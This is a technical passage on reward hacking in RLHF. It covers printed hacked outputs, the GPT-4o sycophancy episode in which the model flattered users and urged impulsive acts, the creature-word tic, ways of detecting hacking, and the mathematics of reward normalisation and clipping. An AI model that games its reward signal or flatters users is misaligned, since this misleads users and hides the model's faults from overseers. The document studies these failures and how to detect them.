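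Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, print two outputs from 2-billion-parameter Gemma models after one epoch of plain PPO. In the first, a user wants slides on VLSI, the design of dense computer chips, in aerospace and defence. The reply begins "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads" and goes on to mention nebulae and celestial gardens. In the second, from a model trained on a different preference dataset, a user wants to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. The reply praises Caribbean beaches, snorkelling and resorts, but the printed excerpt contains no prices and does not mention Las Vegas.

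These two failures would look quite different on a monitoring screen. The reference model would assign low probability to almost every word of the first reply. The second is ordinary holiday prose, and its fault only shows when someone reads it next to the question. Both policies trained with a length penalty of 0.01 points for every token beyond 300, but this did not prevent reward hacking. By the end of that epoch, the policy that wrote about nebulae beat the SFT model in fewer than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons.

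### Habits that reached users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a hypothetical example, a user plans to resign in a fit of temper. A frank answer gets 2.0 from the primary reward and 0.2 from the click reward, while a flattering answer gets 1.5 and 0.9. The primary reward alone favours the frank answer by 0.5,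 but the sum of the two rewards favours the flattering one by 0.2, even though the primary reward has not changed.

OpenAI identified possible causes besides the clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have contributed to the problem. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the mistake more simply as too much focus on short-term feedback.

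The checks before release did not stop the update. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that offline evaluations missed the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but their instructions were about tone and style, and users had reacted well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Those tests measured much the same thing as the new reward, whether users liked an answer at the time, so a policy that has learned to win approval will pass them.

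OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026, explains why the company's GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with creature metaphors. The Deep Feed (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

ChatGPT's "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in "Nerdy" responses as in others. OpenAI applied the reward that encouraged these mentions only in that setting, but mentions elsewhere grew by nearly the same proportion, partly because later training data included outputs that contained them. OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March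 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4 had.

This tic was harmless but hard to detect from averages, because one extra word barely changes an answer's length, perplexity or KL divergence, and few responses used the setting that caused it. Searching for words that appear much more often than in the SFT model's responses would be more likely to find it.

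### Ways of checking the reward model

A held-out judge is the most direct check. Every tenth of an epoch, Fu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, compare the policy's answers with the SFT model's on the test prompts. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first answer. Their test sets held at most 256 prompts. At that size, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so this check can detect a collapse but not a slight decline.

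Judges are also biased, sometimes in the same ways as the reward model. Chen and colleagues warn that both language models and people can overrate answers that are long and well formatted but less helpful. They therefore plot the judge's score against average answer length for many training runs and compare methods at a given length. A developer with a single run can control for length by computing the win rate only over pairs of answers of similar length.

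A second reward model takes less compute to run than a large judge and can score every batch. Beigi and colleagues used one as the gold reward in a simulation, and after plain PPO the proxy reward exceeded it by 1.86 on average. In a real run such a gap is hard to interpret, because two reward models may not share a zero point or a scale. The direction in which each score moves is more informative, and a second score that falls while the first rises is a clear warning. The second model should also learn from different comparisons, because if both learn from raters who preferred long answers, both will probably reward padding.

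Calibration combines the reward model with a judge. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn score gaps into a predicted preference for the policy over the SFT model, averaged over $N$ prompts:

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i)-r(x_i,y_i^{\mathrm{ref}})\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the policy's answer and $y_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's. If the reward model is right, $\bar p$ should match the win rate. Fu and colleagues found that it did at first, in plain PPO and in every run that only rescaled or bounded the scores. Once the predicted preference passed about 0.8, the win rate fell away. For a single pair, 0.8 corresponds to a score gap of 1.39.

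Fu and colleagues also observed that several runs began to fail when the proxy reward reached about 6. That number applies only to their reward model, because training on comparisons does not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Predicted preference avoids this problem by using only the differences between scores, but it relies on those differences still corresponding to preference probabilities. In runs where they had altered the reward model itself, predicted preference and win rate did not match at any stage.

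Researchers can also look for hacked answers in the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while processing text. Huang and colleagues took eight hacked and eight normal responses to the same prompt, averaged each response's last-layer states and measured the cosine similarity of every pair. The average similarity was 0.67 between hacked responses, 0.75 between normal responses and 0.45 between a hacked and a normal response.

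This is a promising way to find more examples of a known hack. However, Huang and colleagues had already sorted the responses by hand, and average similarity doesn't measure how often a detector would misclassify responses. They also found that the hidden states for the same response changed considerably between training steps 60 and 240. A detector built early in a run might therefore stop working later, unless the developer passes the labelled examples through the current policy again.

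Beigi and colleagues report how well their detector separates hacked from normal answers. They compared the trained model's responses with the original model's and fitted a reward function to explain the difference. They then split that function into many small features and selected those that were unusually strong in known hacked answers. The table gives the probability that each method rates a random hacked answer as more suspicious than a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance.

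| Kind of hacking | Proxy reward alone | Simple rule for that kind | Reward features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a gold reward model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

A high proxy reward is thus a weak sign of hacking. A simple rule worked fairly well for length but poorly elsewhere. The feature method did best, but it works only after training has finished and needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack. Neither the feature method nor the hidden-state comparison would have helped with goblins before someone noticed them.

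### What to plot

The most useful plot puts the predicted preference $\bar p$ and the judge's win rate on the same axes, computed from the same answers. If $\bar p$ keeps rising while the win rate falls by more than its margin of error, the policy is exploiting the reward model, and an earlier checkpoint is probably better. If both fall, the optimiser is the more likely cause. Fu and colleagues saw a slight decline of this kind late in their GRPO runs and did not count it as reward hacking.

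Below that plot, the training dashboard should show the median and 95th percentile of the policy's score minus the reference model's score on the same prompt, the average answer length, the KL divergence per token, and the perplexity of the answers under both models. These metrics take little compute and can be tracked at every step, so a sudden change in any of them can trigger an extra round of judging. Runs with several rewards or several kinds of prompt need a separate curve for each. Someone should also read the highest-scoring answers at every checkpoint, because a reader will notice a pattern such as repeated apologies before it shows up in a graph.

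The judge takes the most resources to run, but the curves that are easier to compute cannot replace it. They depend only on the text, the two models' probabilities and the proxy reward, none of which contains the true reward. Take the reward model from the length example, which adds 2 points for every 100 words. Suppose that in one case people want about 200 words, as in that example, and in another they welcome every extra word as much as the reward model predicts. PPO receives the same scores and makes the same updates in both cases, so all these curves are identical. When the answers reach 400 words, the true reward is −2.00 in the first case and 6.83 in the second.

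## Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

A PPO batch contains responses to many prompts, and some training recipes compare every score with the batch average. This assumes that a score of 4 means the same for a piece of code as for an answer about autumn leaves, but training a reward model on comparisons does not guarantee that.

### The level of the scores

To see why comparisons leave the prompt offset open, add any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone to a reward model $r$, so that $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. For any pair of responses to the same prompt,

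$$r'(x,y_w)-r'(x,y_l)=r(x,y_w)+c(x)-r(x,y_l)-c(x)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore the same for $r$ and $r'$ on every pair. A reward model that adds 5 to every coding answer and subtracts 3 from every factual one fits the comparisons exactly as well as a model that does neither, however many comparisons there are.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two rewards which differ only by an offset $c(x)$ have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. In the formula for $\pi^*$ given earlier, adding $c(x)$ multiplies the weight of every response by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, and this common factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. Any harm from the offset must therefore arise during the training steps that lead to that policy.

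In practice, reward models differ in the level of the scores they give. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and measured how much their scores for the same input varied. The scores are on a scale from 1 to 20.

| Kind of prompt | Average variance of the preferred answer's score | Average variance of the gap between the two answers |
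|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If each score had its own independent error, the gaps would vary about twice as much as the scores. They varied less in every row, so much of the disagreement was common to both answers. On reasoning prompts, the scores had a standard deviation of about 2.2 and the gaps only 0.3. (Some of this may be a constant that one model adds to its scores for all prompts, which would do no harm within a single run. The figures don't separate that from offsets that differ between prompts.)

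### The spread of the scores

The comparisons constrain the gap between two answers' scores, since a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer on any prompt. But the gap measures how consistently people choose one answer, not how much better that answer is.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a labeller who picks the truly better response with probability $\sigma(k\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in quality and $k$ is the labeller's skill. A reward model that fits these labels learns a score gap of $k\Delta$. Suppose $\Delta$ is 1 for both a pair of factual answers and a pair of poems, but $k$ is 3 for facts and 0.5 for poems. Labellers then pick the better factual answer 95% of the time and the better poem 62% of the time, and the reward model learns a score gap of 3 for the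 factual answers and 0.5 for the poems. If labellers always agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops.

Responses also vary more for some prompts than for others. In an example by Sun and colleagues, the true rewards for each prompt follow a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation $\sigma_x$. Labellers put 67.5% of pairs in the right order when $k\sigma_x=1$, and 84.3% when $(k\sigma_x)^2=10$. Labels are therefore noisier for prompts with a narrower spread of rewards.

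People could determine the relative levels by comparing responses to different prompts, because the loss on such a pair contains $c(x_1)-c(x_2)$. Sun and colleagues favour these comparisons because, under their assumptions, responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average than responses to the same prompt, which makes them easier to label correctly. However, people must be able to judge sensibly whether, for example, a good explanation of autumn leaves is better than a mediocre piece of code.

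### A batch with two prompts

Suppose a batch holds two answers to a coding prompt, with scores of 4 and 5, and two answers to a factual prompt, with scores of 0 and 1. Normalising over the batch subtracts the mean of all four scores, 2.5, and divides by their standard deviation, 2.06.

| Response | Score | Normalised over the batch | Prompt mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, worse | 4 | +0.73 | −0.5 |
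| Coding, better | 5 | +1.21 | +0.5 |
| Factual, worse | 0 | −1.21 | −0.5 |
| Factual, better | 1 | −0.73 | +0.5 |

If the batch-normalised scores are used as advantages, the update reinforces the worse coding answer and discourages the better factual one. But the reward model would have fitted the human data equally well if its scores for the coding prompt had all been 4 points lower. Both prompts would then have scores of 0 and 1, which batch normalisation would turn into −1 and +1. Subtracting each prompt's own mean gives the right signs whatever constant the reward model adds to that prompt's scores.

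*REINFORCE++* (Hu et al., 2025) describes one version of its method in which every response in the batch answers a different prompt, so there is no group of responses to the same prompt from which to compute a mean. PPO with a critic handles such batches better because the critic predicts a separate reward level for each prompt.

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation also shrinks the useful gap between the two coding answers from 1 to 0.49, much as a lower learning rate would. This happens because the difference between the two prompts accounts for 4 of the total variance of 4.25, or 94%.

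### Why offsets cancel on average

The wrong signs in the table look worse than they are, at least in theory. A number subtracted from all scores for a prompt is called a baseline. If it does not depend on the response, it has no effect on the expected policy gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c(x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=c(x)\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=c(x)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=c(x)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

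The first step uses $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, and the last holds because the probabilities always sum to 1. By this argument, a prompt offset adds noise to the updates but no bias. (Batch normalisation is not covered exactly, because the sampled responses affect the mean and standard deviation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a practical trick that changes the exact gradient.)

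The argument is compatible with the table. The better factual answer has a negative advantage, but the worse one's is more negative. The update lowers the probability of both answers and raises the probability of answers that were not in the batch. When the policy produces those answers, later updates will lower their probability too, and over many batches only the differences between answers still have an effect.

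To see how much noise this involves, suppose the policy gives one of two answers to the coding prompt, each with probability 0.5. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of the better answer is half the advantage when the policy samples that answer, and minus half the advantage when it samples the worse one.

| Subtracted from the scores | Gradient if the better answer comes up | Gradient if the worse answer comes up | Average | Standard deviation |
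|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +2.50 | −2.00 | +0.25 | 2.25 |
| Batch mean, 2.5 | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 | 1.00 |
| Prompt mean, 4.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

The average is the same in every row. Reducing its standard error to 0.25, the size of the average itself, takes 81 samples if we subtract nothing and 16 if we subtract the batch mean.

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the general formula. If $m$ is the prompt's mean score minus the baseline and $s=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, then compared with subtracting the true prompt mean, the variance of an average over $n$ responses increases by

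$$\frac{m^2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2+2m\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,\|s\|^2)}{n}.$$

For large offsets, the first term dominates, so the noise grows with the square of the offset. Because of the second term, the prompt mean is not quite the best baseline. Longer responses tend to have larger gradients and often score higher, so Han and Hu warn that the mean may be far from optimal for language models.

### Where the cancellation fails

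Training may draw only one or a few responses to a prompt, and every update changes which responses come next. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that a baseline can then affect where training ends up. In one test problem, with three actions that gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, they compared baselines 0.5 below and 0.5 above the value that minimises the variance of the gradient, so that both gave the same variance. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best action, while all 15 with the higher baseline reached the best one.

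When the baseline is too low, almost every sampled action has a positive advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it sampled first. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. In a two-action problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse action, depending on the step size. The coding prompt in the batch example has the same problem, since both of its answers have positive advantages. The factual prompt has the opposite problem, since its answers have negative advantages and the policy becomes less likely to repeat whichever one it samples.

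These problems were tiny, and the runs used natural policy gradient, which makes much larger updates for rare actions than ordinary policy gradient does. It is unknown how strong the effect is in a language model. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient finds the best policy when the baseline is the expected reward, even though the variance of the gradient remains unbounded. The baseline helps mainly by making the updates less aggressive, rather than by reducing variance.

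In PPO, the critic has to learn the offset shared by all scores for a prompt, and it may learn it inaccurately. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call an algorithm invariant if two rewards that differ only by such an offset lead to identical updates on the same batch. They prove that PPO is not invariant when the critic has the same initialisation for both rewards.

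For example, the answer "Chlorophyll breaks down" from the first section had a score of 2.0 and token advantages of 0.67, 0.51 and 0.95. With an offset of −3 and the same critic, the score becomes −1.0 and the advantages become −2.04, −2.34 and −2.05. PPO now discourages every token of the answer, although the reward model still ranks it the same against other answers to the prompt. In general, with $\gamma=1$, an offset of $c(x)$ adds $c(x)\lambda^k$ to the advantage of the token $k$ places before the last. The last token receives the full offset, while at $\lambda=0.95$ a token 50 places earlier receives only about 8% of it.

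The condition about initialisation matters because, if the critic's predictions for the prompt had also started 3 points lower, the two shifts would have cancelled and all three advantages would have stayed the same. So the theorem concerns the critic's error and does not imply that PPO ends up with a different policy. Training also moves the critic towards the actual totals, so the error should shrink. If developers initialise the critic from the reward model, as Zheng and colleagues did, its predictions may already include much of the offset. The theorem does not show how large the effect is in a real run.

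The proof that baselines cancel requires every response to count with its full weight, but PPO's clipping removes the gradient from some responses. For example, if a few gradient steps on the same batch raise the better coding answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.65 and lower the worse one's from 0.50 to 0.35, the probability ratios are 1.3 and 0.7. With the prompt's mean score subtracted, both answers have moved past the clipping limits in the right direction, so neither contributes a gradient.

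With the batch-normalised advantages, the better answer still contributes nothing to the gradient. The worse answer has an advantage of +0.73 and a ratio below 1, so PPO pushes its probability back up. The expected gradient for the log-odds of the better answer is −0.17, which undoes some of the progress. This is a bias, so more samples would not remove it.

Han and Hu prove that truncating, masking or clipping the ratios generally makes the gradient depend on constant shifts in the reward. Subtracting the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt removes this dependence, because the shift cancels before the ratios are applied. The direction of the bias depends on the algorithm. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a negative baseline combined with truncated ratios keeps the policy close to the one that generated the responses, which is the opposite of the committal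 behaviour that Chung and colleagues found. Runs that take a single gradient step per batch mostly avoid the problem, but Han and Hu point out that even then the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

No baseline removes **differences in spread**. If the scores for one prompt are $s$ times as widely spread, the expected gradient from its reward is $s$ times as large, and the prompt has more influence on the parameters that all prompts share. The optimal policy also changes, as if the KL penalty for that prompt were $\beta/s$. With $\beta=1$ and equal starting probabilities, the gaps of 3 and 0.5 in the labelling example give an optimal policy that makes the better factual answer 20 times as likely as the worse one, but the better poem only 1.6 times as likely. Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation evens out the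 spread, but this has drawbacks. Whether such differences between tasks also cause reward hacking is a separate question.

### Learning from pairs of responses

Wu and colleagues' remedy, P3O, makes the offset irrelevant by construction. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, and the algorithm uses only the difference between their scores. Before any clipping, and while the policy is still the one that wrote the responses, the gradient is

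$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}\Big].$$

This equals the ordinary policy gradient in expectation, and each response is the baseline for the other. The offset cancels in the first bracket, and the method needs no critic. In the batch example, a difference of 1 favours the better answer to each prompt. Once the policy has changed, the algorithm weights each pair by both probability ratios and clips the two responses either separately or jointly.

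Wu and colleagues compared P3O with PPO and with an online form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on newly generated pairs of responses labelled by the reward model. They tested a policy with 6 billion parameters on summarisation, and policies with 1 billion and 6 billion parameters on dialogue. They tuned the learning rate for PPO, reused it for the other methods, and gave PPO twice as many prompts so that every method trained on the same number of responses.

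On summarisation, P3O with joint clipping reached almost the same top reward at a lower KL divergence, while DPO's divergence was 25% higher at the same reward. On dialogue, P3O again achieved more reward for a given divergence. GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons and to the SFT model's in 69.3%. Proxy reward and judged quality differed in the comparison with DPO, which won 49.5% of comparisons against P3O by reward model score but 45.4% by GPT-4's judgement.

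It is unclear how much of this comes from ignoring the offset, because P3O also drops the critic, treats the whole response as one action and clips differently, and the reported comparisons include no PPO run with the offsets removed from its rewards. Other methods have the same invariance. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, and the leave-one-out method subtracts the average score of the other responses, which for two responses again gives the difference between their scores.

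### What the levels contain

The training loss does not set the general level of scores for each prompt, but these levels are not random. One network scores all prompts, so what it learns about good answers in general can affect each prompt's level. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether these levels help to pick the best responses from a pool that covers many prompts, as developers do when they filter training data.

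They first measured what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts. On HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the share was 45% to 65% for the 18 publicly released scorers they tested and 26% for the human ratings. On its successor, HelpSteer2, it was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. Much of the difference in a reward model's average scores between prompts therefore has no counterpart in the human ratings.

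Differences in average score between prompts do partly reflect response quality, however. Across HelpSteer prompts, the reward models' average scores had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took four responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest raw scores. These responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

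They then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 separately generated responses to the same prompt. This subtraction cannot change the ranking of responses within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models. It changed 23% to 50% of the selected responses, and the new ones had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those they replaced. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows instructions, the pass rate of the selected responses fell by 6 to 11 percentage points.

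Training can also improve the levels directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on human ratings in three ways: with each prompt's correct average rating as a target, with the averages shuffled among prompts, or with no target for the average. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with correct averages selected responses rated 0.11 to 0.12 points higher than the other two. The model with no target ranked responses within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so choosing a model by the usual accuracy test would have led to lower-rated selections.

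None of this justifies leaving the offset in during reinforcement learning. The policy never chooses which prompt to answer, so the only useful comparison is between responses to the same prompt. A developer who filters data across prompts does choose between prompts, and subtracting each prompt's mean score discards information that helps with that choice. It is still unclear whether the better selection leads to a better fine-tuned model. A preliminary test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference.

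## Normalising and clipping rewards and advantages

Developers adjust the reward model's scores before the policy update by subtracting each prompt's mean score, shifting all scores by a constant, dividing them by a standard deviation or cutting off extreme values. They can adjust the advantages in much the same ways. These adjustments take little computation, and many RLHF programs apply several at once. Changing the scores before the KL penalty is applied has a different effect from changing the advantages afterwards.

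### Setting the zero point

Since comparisons leave the reward model's zero arbitrary, a developer can choose it. One way is to score a set of reference answers, such as the SFT model's answers to the training prompts, and subtract their average $b$ from every later score:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-b.$$

Shifting every reward by the same constant changes neither the gaps between responses nor the optimal policy. The shift matters only where training treats zero as special. For example, a fixed score of −1 for an unfinished answer is a penalty if finished answers average 3, but a bonus if they average −5. The critic also has less to learn if typical rewards start near zero.

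Fu and colleagues describe a version by Shen and colleagues (2024) that sets a separate zero for each prompt, using $M$ reference answers to it:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}).$$

This also removes the prompt offset. The reference answers come from a frozen model, so a developer can generate and score them once, and the zero point stays fixed for the whole run.

### Dividing by a standard deviation

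Reward scaling leaves zero alone and divides each score by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards so far:

$$r'(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\sigma}.$$

Scaling rewards by a positive constant preserves their signs, their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that PPO runs progressed the same way with and without scaling, contrary to what Engstrom and colleagues had reported for PPO outside language modelling. In a run without a KL penalty, this happens because the constant also multiplies the gradient, and Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the constant largely cancels.

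With a KL penalty, the factor does not cancel. For any constant $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{r}{s}\Big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1s\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-s\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big).$$

The factor $1/s$ in front doesn't change which policy is best, so dividing the reward by $s$ has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. If $s$ is 4, a $\beta$ of 0.05 is equivalent to 0.2 with the raw reward. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and differ by 1 point in raw score. With an effective $\beta$ of 0.05, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring one $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as the other. With 0.2, the factor is $e^{5}$, or about 148.

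Penalty strengths from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing the spread of the scores in each. Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and found the penalty critical for stable training. They report that Anthropic had used 0.001 and seen no significant effect.

The same problem affects comparisons of reward transformations, which usually hold $\beta$ fixed. One of the methods that Fu and colleagues tested, min-max scaling, uses the lowest and highest scores so far:

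$$r'(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}.$$

Their default penalty strength was 0.005. If the scores in a run spanned 20 points, min-max scaling would have had the same effect as raising it to 0.1. When they raised the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 in a separate test without scaling, the win rate rose and the proxy reward fell. Some of the benefit they found for min-max scaling may therefore come from a stronger penalty. To rule this out, an experimenter could divide $\beta$ by the same factor as the reward, or compare runs at the same KL divergence.

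### Normalising and clipping the reward

Zheng and colleagues thought that stable training needed tighter limits than scaling provides. They subtracted the mean score $\bar r$, divided by the standard deviation and clipped the result, an operation they trace to DeepMind's work on video games:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\bar r}{\sigma},\,-\delta,\,\delta\Big).$$

Without clipping, this transformation is linear, so it preserves the order of the responses and the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores. Clipping never puts a lower-scoring response above a higher-scoring one, but it gives the same reward to all responses past the limit on the same side. One of the limits tested was $\delta=0.3$. If scores are normally distributed, 76% of them lie beyond that limit and are clipped to exactly +0.3 or −0.3.

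The clipped runs were more stable than plain PPO, but at $\delta=0.3$ the monitored metrics still rose slowly, and Zheng and colleagues inferred that the policy would collapse there too with longer training. With looser limits, the policy changed more and reached a higher proxy reward, but this did not mean better answers in human evaluation. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the best limit is difficult to find in a few trials and suggested combining a loose limit with other constraints. In later PPO experiments by Fu and colleagues, neither running normalisation nor clipping at one running standard deviation from the mean prevented reward hacking.

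### Why clipping delays reward hacking

Normalisation cannot remove the incentive to exploit the reward model, because it does not change which response scores highest. Clipping can remove part of the incentive by giving a hacked answer the same reward as a good one, but this equality is temporary when rewards are normalised using the mean and standard deviation of rewards for the policy's own recent answers.

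The earlier length example shows this. Its reward model adds 2 points per 100 words, while true reward peaks at 200 words. The table gives the normalised and clipped rewards of three answers at different stages of training, with $\delta=1$ and a running standard deviation of 1.

| Running mean of the scores | 200 words | 300 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (typical answer has 100 words) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
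| 2.83 (200 words) | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 4.83 (300 words) | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| *True reward* | 2.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

At first the policy gains nothing by writing more than 200 words. Once it typically writes 200 words, that length earns an average reward and 300 words earns more. By the last stage, the best of the three answers receives the lowest possible reward. The clipped reward always stays between −1 and +1, but the raw score has no fixed upper limit. This is consistent with the results of Fu and colleagues, who found that the win rate started to fall at a proxy reward of about 6 under plain PPO, running normalisation and running clipping alike. When they instead capped the raw reward at a fixed value, lowering the cap reduced reward hacking.

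The running statistics can also lag behind the policy, which would explain why clipping delays the collapse. Suppose the average score rises steadily from 0 to 8, with a standard deviation of 1 within each batch. Over the whole history, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation 2.5, so clipping at one standard deviation above the mean sets the limit at 6.5. About 93% of the current answers score above that and receive the same reward, which leaves PPO little to learn from. If the average stays at 8 for as long again, the limit rises to about 8.8. Only 22% of the answers then exceed it, so for most answers a higher score again brings a higher reward.

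A developer can avoid the drift by computing the mean and standard deviation once, on reference answers, and keeping them fixed. The clipping limit then corresponds to the same raw score throughout the run. If the limit is too low, however, good answers soon reach it and training stops improving them.

### Normalising advantages across a batch

The next adjustment comes after PPO has added the KL penalty and computed the advantages. Standard PPO code normalises them within each minibatch, the part of the batch that it uses for one gradient step:

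$$\hat A'_t=\frac{\hat A_t-\mathrm{mean}(\hat A)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat A)}.$$

Normalisation keeps the order of the advantages but can change their signs. The tokens of "Chlorophyll breaks down" had advantages of 0.67, 0.51 and 0.95. If they made up a whole minibatch, their normalised values would be −0.22, −1.10 and +1.32, and PPO would make the first two tokens less likely. Real minibatches hold thousands of tokens, and their average advantage is close to zero if the critic is accurate, so sign changes mostly affect small advantages.

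Dividing advantages by their standard deviation keeps updates at a similar size however large the rewards are. It does not change the balance between reward and KL penalty, because the advantage already includes both. If a developer divides the scores by 4 before adding the penalty, the penalty becomes four times as strong relative to the scores, and normalising the advantages does not undo this.

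Zheng and colleagues found that strictly clipping the normalised advantages had much the same effect as clipping the rewards, including stability over a limited training period. They recommend constraining the reward instead, because the advantage clipping limit was harder to tune. In their tests, changes to the advantages also conflicted with clipping the critic's loss. Training converged both when they combined reward scaling with a clipped critic loss and when they normalised and clipped only the rewards and advantages.

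A minibatch is a small sample, and when training runs on many processors, each might use a different mean. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore compute the advantage statistics over the whole batch in *OpenRLHF*, an open-source training program. They list this and reward normalisation among eleven measures for stabilising PPO. Their PPO model beat the SFT model in 63.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, but they did not test each measure's contribution.

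*REINFORCE++* applies whole-batch normalisation without a critic. In its basic version, the advantage at token $t$ is the response's score minus the KL penalties from that token onwards, and the algorithm then normalises over the batch:

$$A_t=r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad A'_t=\frac{A_t-\mathrm{mean}_{\mathrm{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\mathrm{batch}}(A)}.$$

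In a batch of a thousand or more responses, a single response hardly affects the mean or standard deviation of the rewards. But subtracting one mean from the whole batch doesn't remove differences in average reward between prompts.

### PPO-max and the need for a KL penalty

After testing the adjustments to rewards and advantages, Zheng and colleagues compared ways of constraining the policy. All the methods they tried could make training converge, but only the KL penalty and an entropy bonus kept it stable for long. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. It needed a limit, and changing that limit by 10% made the run fail, so they recommend the KL penalty. A weaker KL penalty led to higher proxy rewards and moved the policy further from the SFT model.

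Their final recipe, PPO-max, first normalises and clips each reward using the historical mean and variance, then adds the KL penalty. It also

- starts the critic from the reward model and trains it further before PPO begins;
- clips the critic's loss and limits the overall size of the gradient;
- keeps only a small buffer of past responses;
- continues some training on ordinary pretraining text, to limit forgetting.

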